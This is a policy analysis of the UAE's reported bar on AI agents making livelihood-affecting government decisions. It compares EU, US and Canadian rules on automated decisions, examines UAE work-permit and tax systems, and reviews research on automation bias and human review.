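The choice between a threshold and a prohibition will matter more if agents improve as much as the government hopes. WAM listed a 90% gain in accuracy among the November strategy's targets. If that means 90% fewer errors, the officials' 1,000 mistakes would fall to 100. That improvement could justify letting agents decide under a threshold, but under a prohibition it would only justify having officials use better software.

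Prohibiting the accurate agent could still be reasonable, because its 10 errors come from last year's cases, and a software update or a new kind of applicant could change the error rate without warning. Al Olama also said that people can lose trust in these systems quickly and that regaining it is hard, according to Al Bayan. Ten families ruined by a machine might damage trust more than a thousand mistakes by officials. Both reasons weaken as an agent builds a longer record.

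A permanent prohibition needs a justification that does not depend on error rates. Al Olama said, according to Sky News Arabia, that technology should support people in sensitive decisions, not replace them. Someone who loses a pension might reasonably want a person to have considered her case and to answer for the result, even if an AI agent never made mistakes.

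## Which decisions affect a livelihood

Read literally, the bar could rule out passport renewal, which Al Olama gave as an example of a safe task. An Emirati airline pilot needs a valid passport to fly abroad, so an agent that mishandles her renewal could cost her weeks of pay. Khaleej Times reported the rule as covering decisions that "could affect" a person's livelihood, and almost any official act could do that, including issuing a plumber's parking permit or scheduling roadworks outside a shop.

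Al Olama can't have meant all of this, and presumably had in mind some threshold for how likely, large or direct the effect must be. Sky News Arabia came closest to reporting one, writing that agents need clear controls when a decision affects people's futures, economic opportunities or basic rights. But that covers much more than income, and "clear controls" is weaker than a ban. An opinion article on the Indian business site NDTV Profit also proposed giving AI more freedom over low-stakes, reversible tasks than over decisions that affect livelihoods, and acknowledged that the two would be hard to separate.

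### Direct and indirect effects

A shopkeeper can no longer trade legally if a ministry refuses to renew his licence. A software flag for inspection doesn't change his income immediately, but it may lead to an inspector closing the shop. An agent that picks every inspection target therefore has some power over who stays in business, even though it doesn't close shops itself.

A definition limited to refusals and closures would miss the power to open an investigation, but one that included every contributing step would cover the software that sorts the ministry's post. Canada draws the line at whether a step involves judgement. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats opening an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision in its own right. The directive applies to software that estimates the probability of fraud, but not to a program that only checks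 whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field.

An agent can also harm someone by doing nothing. If it leaves a trader's renewal in a queue until his licence expires, he is in the same position as if it had refused him. OMB, the White House budget office, warns American agencies about cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action".

### Adverse and favourable decisions

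Favourable decisions, which grant something or let it continue, also affect livelihoods, since getting a work permit changes a person's income as much as being refused one. The bar as reported does not distinguish them from adverse decisions.

A rule meant to protect people's income has much less reason to stop AI agents from approving applicants than from refusing them. An agent that wrongly refuses a taxi driver takes away his income, whereas a wrong approval may put his passengers at risk. That risk is a good reason to check his driving record, but it has little to do with protecting his livelihood.

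Some decisions are partly favourable. A driver may ask for a three-year licence and get a one-year licence, or get his renewal on condition that he buys a newer car he can't afford. A ministry could handle most of these cases by comparing the result with what the person asked for or already had. If the result is worse in any respect, the decision is adverse and an official should make it. This test doesn't work well when the government caps the number of licences, because giving the last licence to one driver means refusing the next.

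### Temporary losses and losses to companies

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a single mother whose childcare benefits stop just as her rent is due, because an agent has flagged her bank activity, and a widow whose pension stops because two databases conflict. Both women might eventually get all their money back, so if the definition covered only permanent losses, an agent would be allowed to stop their payments.

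The length of an interruption is also a poor guide to the harm it does. A salaried manager with savings can probably cope with a ten-day delay to a payment, but a driver who lives on each day's fares loses about a third of his monthly income if he can't work for ten days. Officials can't look up every applicant's savings, so a practical rule would have to set a fixed limit, such as a few days without income, even though it will be too generous for some people and too strict for others.

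Decisions about companies raise a similar problem. If a ministry withdraws a restaurant's licence, its order names only the business, but twenty cooks and waiters may lose their wages. But if every decision about an employer counted, the bar would cover a routine tax assessment of a large bank. It seems reasonable to include decisions that stop a firm from operating or from employing a particular person, and to leave out those that only reduce its profits. Including such decisions matters especially in the UAE, where employers normally apply for their foreign workers' permits, so a refusal addressed to a company can decide whether someone may work in the country.

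### How the EU, the United States and Canada draw the line

Four existing sets of rules deal with much the same problem, and none of them depends on the word "livelihood".

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Refusing a licence has a legal effect, because it changes what the person may do. The right also covers decisions that don't change someone's legal position but still affect them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online loan application being refused automatically.

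In practice Article 22 is a ban with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A government would normally rely on the last exception, so a parliament can permit automated refusals if it also provides safeguards. The article does not usually apply once an official takes a real part in the decision, although the EU's highest court has extended it to some credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of permitted cases, still including decisions authorised by law.

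Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. It also includes systems for hiring and managing workers and for examining applications for residence permits.

A high-risk use is still legal. The supplier has to manage the system's risks and document how it works, and the authority using it has to assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies generally also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. An EU amendment has postponed these duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

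In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including access to employment and to critical government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit or detecting fraud against government services.

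An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The requirements do not bar software from making the initial decision.

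The memorandum was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, applied it to hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not consider AI a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If the official only approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that, on OPM's reading, the stricter rules probably don't apply to tools that support the evaluation of applicants. Whether those rules apply therefore depends largely on how an agency that wants to use more AI interprets "principal basis".

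**Canada's impact levels.** The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to decisions that affect "legal rights, privileges or interests". The government's scope guide extends this to any decision with "the potential to affect" them, which is about as broad as the UAE's "could affect". A test this broad is workable in Canada because meeting it triggers an assessment, and only the most serious cases require a human decision. The UAE uses similar wording for a ban, so it has much more reason to define its terms narrowly.

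For the assessment, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and their percentage score places the system in one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* takes into account people's economic interests, how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. Under the directive's 2023 text, software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to The Button Newsletter, a vendor's bulletin.

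Under this scoring, the severity of the harm alone can't put a system in Level III, because questions about the decision and its impact on people account for only 60 of the 169 points. A system that scored the maximum on those questions and nothing elsewhere would get 36%, which is Level II, so it could decide without a human. Real systems would also get points for their data and design.

Good safeguards can also lower a system's level. Suppose a system scores 92 points, or 54%, which puts it in Level III. If the department scores at least 80% on the separate questions about safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves about 46%, which puts the system in Level II, where a human decision is no longer required.

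The Government of Canada also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. Al Olama, by contrast, wants to keep agents away from livelihoods partly because nobody yet knows what they can do. His approach seems safer for AI agents, because a department should not get a lower risk score for understanding its agent poorly.

Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious than the country's questionnaire. It recommends that a person confirm any action that approves something, spends money or updates a record, "unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". This is probably the closest foreign equivalent of the UAE bar, although it is only guidance and covers approvals as well as refusals.

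### One taxi driver under five rules

Suppose a taxi driver named Samir owns his car and lives on his fares. He applies to renew his licence two weeks before it expires. The software wrongly matches him to a man of the same name who has a conviction for dangerous driving, and it refuses the renewal. No official looks at the file. Samir appeals and gets his licence back, but only after six weeks off the road.

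Local authorities usually license taxis. The American and Canadian rules bind only federal bodies, so they would not help most real taxi drivers, but the EU's rules also apply to local authorities. In the table, a national ministry issues Samir's licence so that all five rules can be compared. The last column covers the case where an agent approves him instead of refusing him.

| Rule | An AI agent refuses | A fixed-rule program refuses | An AI agent approves |
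|---|---|---|---|
| UAE bar | Banned | Probably outside the bar | Banned, if read literally |
| GDPR Article 22 | Banned unless a law permits it with safeguards | Same | Same on paper, but Samir has no reason to object |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Probably not on the list | Outside the Act | Probably not on the list |
| US memorandum | Legal after testing and assessment, with human review | Outside the memorandum | Legal after testing and assessment |
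| Canadian directive | Legal at Levels I and II; a human must decide at III and IV | Same, unless it only applies a clear legal criterion | Same as for a refusal |

Most surprisingly, the list in Annex III of the AI Act doesn't seem to cover decisions about taxi licences. It has a category for employment and "access to self-employment", but the specific uses under that heading concern recruiting and managing workers. A licence isn't an essential public benefit either. If the same software had wrongly stopped Samir's unemployment benefit, the list would clearly have covered it. A court might read the categories more generously, but lists tend to protect people less well in situations their drafters didn't think of.

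Under the American rules, the ministry would probably have to treat the software as high-impact because it controls Samir's access to work. The ministry would have had to test the system in advance, and Samir would be entitled to a human review. But he got a human review in the example and still lost six weeks of fares. A right to appeal protects his income only if someone hears the appeal before his old licence runs out.

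In Canada the result would depend on the score, and a department might argue that six weeks is a short and reversible interruption. Even at Level II, though, it would have to tell Samir the main reasons for the refusal. That could help him, because if the letter mentioned a conviction for dangerous driving, he could show that same day that it was someone else's.

The UAE bar protects Samir best if the software is an agent, because it stops the refusal before he loses any money. If the ministry used a fixed-rule program that made the same mistake with his name, the bar would probably not apply. The American OMB memorandum has the same gap, since it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

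### A broad bar or a narrow one

Under a broad bar, a ministry can't exempt a decision by arguing that its effects last only six weeks, or that closing a restaurant affects a company and not its waiters. Nobody has to decide in advance which of several hundred decisions are serious enough to be covered. These advantages justify a fair amount of delay while agents are new and their failures are hard to predict.

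But a broad bar also blocks quick approvals, which people want, and the extra work for officials adds up. Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 licence renewals a year and 95,000 are straightforward. At ten minutes each, the straightforward ones take officials almost 16,000 hours. Letting an agent approve them would free enough time to spend about three extra hours on each of the 5,000 doubtful cases, and an official would probably discover Samir's mistaken identity well within three hours. These figures are invented, and a ministry might cut staff instead of giving them harder cases. Still, a bar that covers approvals could leave officials with less time for the applicants it is meant to protect.

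A narrower bar might require an official's decision before software could refuse, reduce, suspend or withdraw a permission, payment or legal status whose ordinary purpose is to let people earn or receive an income. Software would also need an official's decision to leave an application for one undecided past its deadline. Refusing Samir would then require an official's decision, but approving him would not. The rule would protect the widow's pension and the restaurant's licence, and would apply to fixed-rule programs as well as agents.

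The words "ordinary purpose" would let ministries classify documents in advance, without looking into each applicant's circumstances. The rule would not cover passports, because most people don't need one to work. The airline pilot would lose some protection, though renewing early would leave time to fix most mistakes. The rule would also not cover flags for inspection. An assessment like Canada's suits them better than a ban, since a flag may lead to nothing.

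The main weakness of a narrow bar is enforcement. If each ministry classifies its own decisions, it can label an awkward one as routine, especially under pressure to adopt agents quickly. American agencies also classify their own systems, but OMB requires them to publish a summary and justification whenever they decide that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. Canadian departments must publish their completed assessments. With a similar rule, a UAE ministry could still leave taxi licences off its list, but drivers could find out and complain before the software refused anyone a licence.

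## Work permits and other UAE services already automated

Working in the UAE without a valid work permit is illegal, according to the UAE Government's *Work permits*, so refusing someone a permit is a livelihood decision by almost any definition. The labour ministry, MoHRE, was already using AI to process permits a year before Al Olama announced the bar.

### How an employer gets a permit

For a worker recruited from abroad, the ministry's service page, MoHRE's *Issuance of a New Work Permit*, lists the conditions, and a Gulf News guide, Rasheed's *Secure UAE work permits from outside the country in four simple steps*, describes the procedure:

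1. The company gets a quota, which is an allowance of permits it may apply for.
2. Someone authorised to sign for the company submits the worker's photograph, passport copy and signed job offer. Skilled jobs also require a degree or diploma, and jobs such as nursing require a professional licence.
3. The ministry checks the documents. It also checks that the worker is an adult with no other active permit, and that the company's own licence is valid.
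4. If anything is missing, the ministry asks the company to complete the file.
5. If everything is in order, the ministry approves the permit and the company pays the fees.

The ministry aims to finish within two working days. Rasheed's *MoHRE launches upgraded UAE work permits, adds 13 types* reports that the ministry announced in June 2026 that it had stopped asking for supporting documents. This is presumably because it can get much of the information from other agencies. The service page still lists the documents.

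That page classifies the permit as an "employer service" of a "procedural" type. The employer does apply for it, but the worker usually has more to lose if the application fails. If officials relied on labels like these to sort services by risk, they could easily have put work permits among the 70% where AI is acceptable.

### Quotas and the Eye system

When MoHRE (2024) presented an AI system to take over routine quota requests, it explained that a committee had been reviewing every request by hand. According to MoHRE's *Achieving a New Milestone in Eliminating Bureaucracy and Advancing Digital Transformation* (2025), the system now grants a first quota automatically after checking the company's eligibility. When a company asks for more permits, predictive models estimate how many workers it needs, and the system approves some requests by itself. If the system finds the quota insufficient,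 the case goes to the committee.

The ministry says the system granted nearly 900,000 quotas between January and October 2025 and cut decision time from 10 days to one second. The one-second figure applies only to requests that needed no human. From February to October, the ministry automated about 175,000 of 310,000 requests, so officials presumably handled the other 135,000, or 44%. The ministry did not say what happens to a new company that fails the eligibility check.

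Once a company has its quota, a second system, called Eye, checks the permit application. MoHRE (2025) launched Eye in October 2025 and said that it uses "an AI Agent" to verify that photographs, passports and academic certificates are accurate and authentic. An announcement that MoHRE (2025) published a few days earlier also listed identity cards and employment contracts. Eye uses one program to read the text in scanned documents and another to analyse images. "Approval is granted based on an automated analysis", according to the announcement, and officials step in only in exceptional cases, which the announcement did not define.

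Eye may not be an agent in the usual sense. The ministry describes a set of checks that would be much the same for every application, and does not suggest that the software chooses its own steps. It sounds more like a fixed-rule program that uses machine learning to read documents. But the ministry calls it an agent, and did so again in February 2026, so the government would find it awkward to exempt Eye from the bar by arguing that it is not one.

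### What the 13 million transactions include

MoHRE reported completing about 13 million transactions "without human intervention" between 1 January and 10 December 2025. The total covers a wide range of services, not just work permits, and the ministry gave no breakdown. It also combines AI with ordinary automation, so some of the transactions may have involved no AI.

A smaller figure has a similar problem. In December the ministry wrote that the quota system had processed over 11 million transactions by October. Two months later, MoHRE (2026) credited over 11 million to the "AI verification agent" that checks permit documents. The ministry probably used one overall number for both systems, though their totals may simply be similar. The figures are good evidence that MoHRE relies heavily on software, but they don't show how many permits the software has decided or how many applications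 failed.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how many officials would be needed to review these transactions again. According to the February announcement, reviewing a transaction used to take 10 minutes and now takes less than one. At 10 minutes each, 11 million transactions would take about 1.8 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 1,000 people. If officials reviewed only refusals, and 5% of applications were refused (an invented figure), about 50 people could do it. The government therefore has a strong reason to read the bar as covering only refusals.

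Applicants would lose little time under that narrower reading. The ministry already aims to process a permit in two working days, and a company that would otherwise be wrongly refused would surely prefer to wait a few more days for an official to look at the file.

### Whether software refuses permits

MoHRE does not appear to have disclosed whether Eye can refuse an application. Its announcements describe automatic approvals and mention officials for exceptional cases. Officials may therefore make every refusal, or Eye may reject ordinary failures itself and pass on only the cases it can't classify.

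The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (1) of 2022* allows "the Ministry" to decline to issue or renew a permit if someone proves that the company submitted false documents, does not really operate, or has broken the rules on paying wages through the official system. It too does not specify whether a person has to decide that the proof is good enough. Software could check a wage record fairly easily, but finding out whether a company really operates may require a visit.

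The ministry can also suspend new permits for a company that houses its workers badly or faces allegations of human trafficking, according to the UAE Government's page. These rules exist to protect workers, but someone can lose a job offer because of what the employer did to other people. If the permit software blocks applications from suspended companies, it only enforces a decision the ministry has already made, so the human judgement that matters is in the decision to suspend.

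An application may also fail without a formal refusal. Suppose a private hospital applies for a permit for a nurse from Pakistan, and glare on the scan of her passport makes Eye misread the number. Eye might return the file for a better copy, pass it to an official, or reject it. Returning it is the mildest result and fits Rasheed's description of how the ministry treats incomplete files. But a busy hospital might ignore the request and hire its second choice. The ministry's records would show an incomplete application, and the nurse, who was not the applicant, might not find out that she lost the job because of a bad scan.

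### Screening applicants by skill

On 30 April 2026 the government announced a more ambitious system, which from May would use algorithms to assess the workers themselves on their skills, education, experience and knowledge. Khaleej Times' *UAE to use AI, robotics to screen work permit applicants from May* (2026) reported that the Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP) had developed it with MoHRE. Officials linked the project to the programme for agentic AI, but did not say that the system was an agent. The "robotics" may be office software that imitates a clerk's clicks and typing, which MoHRE had used to check documents in 2024.

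Gulf News' *The initiative is built on AI, smart algorithms, and robotics technologies* gives the same criteria. Like Khaleej Times, it doesn't say what happens to someone who scores badly. The system might refuse a permit, move the applicant back in a queue, or advise an official. Emirates 24|7's *UAE launches AI-powered hiring project to raise labour market productivity* reported that the system would help the authorities match talent with labour market needs, which sounds more like advice.

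This system is harder to reconcile with the bar than Eye is. An official can check Eye's answer in a minute because a passport is either valid or not, but deciding whether a cook with fifteen years' experience and no diploma is skilled enough for the UAE takes judgment. Officials described the evaluation as "objective", and software may well apply the same criteria to everyone, but somebody still has to decide how many years of experience count as equal to a diploma. If a low score leads to an automatic refusal, the cook loses an income because of that choice, even if the software makes no mistake.

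### Tax audits, inspections and building permits

**Tax audits.** The tax-audit agent helps auditors check files and is meant to make audits faster, The National reported. In Zawya's *UAE tax system adopts proactive, smart solutions to serve society*, the Federal Tax Authority's director general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, described the authority's wider use of AI in similar terms, listing data analysis, risk assessment and the processing of requests. These tasks are all preparatory, but a false alarm could still leave a small shop with weeks of work answering questions.

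The authority's chairman, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, wants to go further. According to WAM's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026), he spoke in April of AI "capable of making highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed" across financial management, while staff concentrate on planning and oversight. The authority already lets kiosks process tourists' value-added tax (VAT) refunds without staff, in an average of 70 seconds. These decisions are in the tourists' favour and rarely affect their livelihoods. The authority has not announced an agent that compares two databases and then issues a tax bill, which would be much closer to Robodebt.

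**Labour inspections.** MoHRE uses a risk-prediction system to choose which companies to inspect. Rasheed reports in *UAE labour market* that MoHRE inspectors made about 212,000 visits in the first half of 2026. Another tool checks inspectors' photographs for safety violations and writes reports automatically. MoHRE (2025) called this tool a "key enabler for inspectors", so people seem to remain in charge of penalties.

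There is little public evidence of how well the targeting works. MoHRE reports that it covers 100% of high-risk companies, but if the same system decides which companies are high-risk, this shows only that inspectors follow the system's advice. Rasheed credits the new approach with a 15% fall in the number of companies found breaking the law. Companies may be behaving better, but inspectors would also find fewer violations if the software sent them to the wrong places.

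Some inspections protect livelihoods by uncovering unpaid wages. If the government read the bar broadly enough to stop software from choosing which employers to inspect, that might spare a few employers unnecessary visits but leave more workers without their pay.

**Building permits in Dubai.** Dubai Municipality is developing an agent that will issue building permits for villas without human intervention. It will read the drawings, check them against the building code and decide instantly, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai redefines the future of building permits with an AI system*. Over 26 weeks, the municipality plans to test the agent, try it with selected engineering firms and then extend it to all villas. Staff will review only exceptional cases.

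The municipality has been clearer than MoHRE about unsuccessful applications. It says the agent will tell applicants when they need to change a design or supply more information. A delay could cost a builder some income, but a villa permit mainly concerns the safety of the building. A wrong approval is the greater danger, because a villa with a structural fault could kill someone. If the bar covers life as well as livelihood, as in WAM's version, approvals deserve at least as much caution as refusals. However, the project belongs to an emirate, so the federal bar may not apply to it.

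### How these systems compare with the bar

The table gives the most likely classification of each system. "Undisclosed" means that the official descriptions leave the point open.

| System | Is it an agent? | Does it decide or prepare? | Can the outcome be adverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit quotas | Probably not; it uses predictive models | Decides some requests | Known decisions are approvals; a committee handles at least some other cases |
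| Eye | MoHRE calls it one, but it seems to follow a set procedure | Decides approvals | Undisclosed |
| Applicant screening | Undisclosed | Evaluates people; who decides is undisclosed | Probably, if a low score counts against someone |
| Tax-audit agent | The government calls it one | Prepares | Yes, if an auditor acts on its findings |
| Labour inspections | Probably not | Prepares | Yes, if an inspector finds a violation |
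| Dubai building permits | The municipality calls it one | Meant to decide | Yes, but mostly requests to change a design |

Every federal system here arguably complies with the bar. The quota system and the inspection tools are not agents, so the bar doesn't apply to them. The tax-audit agent only helps auditors. Eye approves applications and leaves exceptions to officials, and an approval doesn't endanger anyone's livelihood. The screening system may only advise. This argument is strongest under Al Bayan's milder version of the bar.

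The argument is weakest for Eye. It assumes that "exceptional cases" include every refusal, which MoHRE has not confirmed. It also assumes that the bar covers only adverse decisions, although the wording in Khaleej Times does not limit it to those. If that wording is exact and Eye is an agent, its approvals already break the rule.

Taken literally, the sentence Gulf News quoted would also rule out the tax-audit agent, at least for small businesses. Al Olama probably did not mean this, since the government had launched the agent with some ceremony only five months earlier and he gave no sign on the panel that it would have to be withdrawn.

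Al Olama was probably describing a limit on what the government will hand over to agents in future, not judging software that MoHRE already used. The public evidence is not enough to say that these systems breach the bar. An automated refusal by Eye or by the screening system would be very hard to defend, because someone would lose a chance to earn a living without any official having looked at the case. MoHRE could remove most of the doubt by publishing how many applications it refuses and how many of those refusals an official decided.

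### What has happened since 14 October

No official appears to have explained how the bar applies to work permits, and MoHRE does not appear to have announced any change to Eye, the quota system or the screening of applicants. In November, Gulf News' *UAE cuts paperwork for 13 types of work permits* again described faster permits with fewer documents, but much of the article repeated the June announcement, including an invitation to comment by 30 July. It did not mention the bar or any new check by officials.

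Other parts of the government have kept expanding their use of agents. Legit.ng's *UAE Launches AI Assistant to Help Foreigners Renew Residence and Work Permits* reported that the Cabinet had ordered all federal entities to connect their services to Mira. The tax authority held a competition in November to find uses for agentic AI. In WAM's *Federal Tax Authority organises Agentic Tax Hackathon* (2026), Al Mulla repeated the 50% target without mentioning any exception.

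The industry ministry has begun using agents for a package of services that includes industrial permits, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology Streamlines Services for Industrial Investors*. The article quotes the ministry's undersecretary, who came a little closer to acknowledging a limit by saying that the system acts "in accordance with approved permissions and controls". He did not say what the permissions were.

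This silence is only weak evidence that ministries are ignoring the bar. Less than two months have passed, and a ministry whose officials already decide every refusal might see no need to change anything.

In late November, MoHRE announced that it wants to use AI to help resolve disputes between workers and employers, and opened a public survey that runs to the end of December. Gulf News' *Could AI help resolve your labour complaint faster?* reports that the ideas include automatically calculating what a worker is owed and having AI propose settlements. The ministry settled 185,793 disputes in the first half of 2026, so even a small error rate would affect many people's pay.

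In one question, MoHRE asks whether people support AI-proposed settlements, oppose them, or would support them only if a qualified specialist reviewed each one. It would have little reason to ask if it understood the bar to require an official wherever an agent affects someone's income. The ministry may think the bar doesn't apply, because a proposal is not a decision and either side can presumably turn it down. But a cleaner who is owed three months' wages and has no other way to work out the total may well accept whatever figure the software gives her.

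## Whether a human decides when an agent recommends

A ministry could have an official sign every livelihood decision and still let an AI agent do nearly all the work beforehand. No reporter who covered Al Olama's remarks wrote that agents may not gather evidence, score and rank claims, or draft the decision. Only a very literal reading of the sentence Gulf News quoted would rule out these tasks.

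### One claim, from first flag to final letter

In an invented case, Mariam, a seamstress, receives Dh3,000 a month in income support, which stops if her income goes above a limit. Her brother starts sending her Dh4,000 a month to pay off her son's hospital bill. The scheme's rules exempt help with medical bills.

1. The agent searches 50,000 files and picks out Mariam's, because more money is reaching her bank account.
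2. It collects her bank records and checks the employment register, but does not ask her about the transfers.
3. It classifies the transfers as income.
4. It calculates a 94% chance that she is over the limit and moves her file to the top of the queue.
5. It recommends stopping the payment, and drafts a letter to Mariam and a half-page summary that mentions "regular undeclared income".
6. An official reads the summary and approves the letter.
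7. The payment stops.

The official formally decides at step 6, but step 3 settles the outcome in practice, because once the transfers count as income, the score, the summary and the letter all follow. He could still undo the mistake by opening the bank records, noticing who was sending the money and ringing Mariam to ask why, but nothing in the summary gives him a reason to do so.

An agent makes many choices before it recommends a decision, and the official may see only the recommendation. Older software usually left less for the official to miss. A credit-scoring model, for example, produces one number for a person to accept or reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of human oversight assume this kind of system.

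### How people treat advice from software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. Thirty-one caseworkers had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

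To measure the effect of bad advice, they looked at 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without help got 38% of these right. A wrong suggestion cut that to 18.5%, while a correct one raised it to 73%. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy also had almost no relationship to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

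Even so, the advice helped on average. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were wrong on 27–47% of the questions, still scored 8 percentage points higher than those with no help. The experiment may overstate the danger for a benefits office, because these caseworkers advise applicants on many programmes and do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official who specialises in one benefit and can check the rulebook should do better.

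Officials can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. At Sweden's Public Employment Service, an algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends a support programme for those with poor prospects. Caseworkers make the final decision. Jobseekers meet whichever caseworker is free, so the assignment is close to random. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses this to estimate what would have happened if the caseworkers had always followed the algorithm.

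The employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Overall employment also fell where caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often.

These officials clearly made their own decisions, and the results were slightly worse. Poor judgement does not fully explain this. When caseworkers excused people from a programme because they seemed likely to find a job, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that some caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims, such as fairness between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to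 programmes. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, an experiment from April 2026, compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The cadets' training may have made them less gullible, but it did not seem to make them more willing to follow good advice.

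Selective adherence is the tendency to accept advice when it fits a view one already holds. If Mariam's official believes that seamstresses hide cash income, he will find the agent's summary convincing, but he might have questioned the same summary about a retired judge. Participants in an experiment on predictions of teachers' performance were more inclined to follow a forecast of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the forecast came from an algorithm or a human expert.

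Similar evidence comes from American courts, where judges see a score that estimates a defendant's risk. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that judges often decide more harshly about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. A ministry that only counted how often its officials disagree with an agent would miss this problem, because an official might reject one recommendation in ten overall but none for applicants of a particular nationality.

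### When reviewers catch errors

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions when the score was wrong, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. They presumably had the original report to compare with the score. Mariam's official has nothing to compare with the agent's recommendation unless he opens the bank records.

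Knowing the work also seems to help people resist automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies found automation bias among experts doing realistic work, but the effect was much weaker.

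This makes the Los Angeles results a poor guide to how often a specialist would be fooled, but officials may still have the same problem. Green describes London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when a correction took extra work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier findings that time pressure and complicated tasks can increase reliance on software, while having to answer to other people reduces it.

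*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado with eight state officials who decide unemployment claims. The officials drafted follow-up questions to workers and employers on 200 old claims. In alternate weeks, a language model suggested topics and wrote a first draft. All eight officials said it was important to edit the model's drafts, so they were not simply approving them.

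The model did not measurably improve the average quality of officials' questions, and it saved only about four seconds per case. But when reviewers compared questions without knowing who wrote them, they preferred those that officials wrote without AI during the trial in 56% of comparisons, and those originally sent to claimants in 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the trial officials may have been more experienced, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. The trial officials also had no backlog to clear. This is some evidence that giving staff more time can improve quality more than giving them software, though the trial did not test whether officials would notice a wrong recommendation.

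### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has had to decide whether software can make a decision that someone else formally takes. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a lender that refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts.

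OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, would not apply to the score.

The CJEU disagreed. A German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because the company that understood the score could deny having decided anything, and the bank that refused the loan could not explain the score.

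The ruling depends on how lenders behave. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, a credit score was not obviously a decision, and the judges relied on the German court's description of how third parties used it. If banks had regularly lent to people with low scores, the result might have been different.

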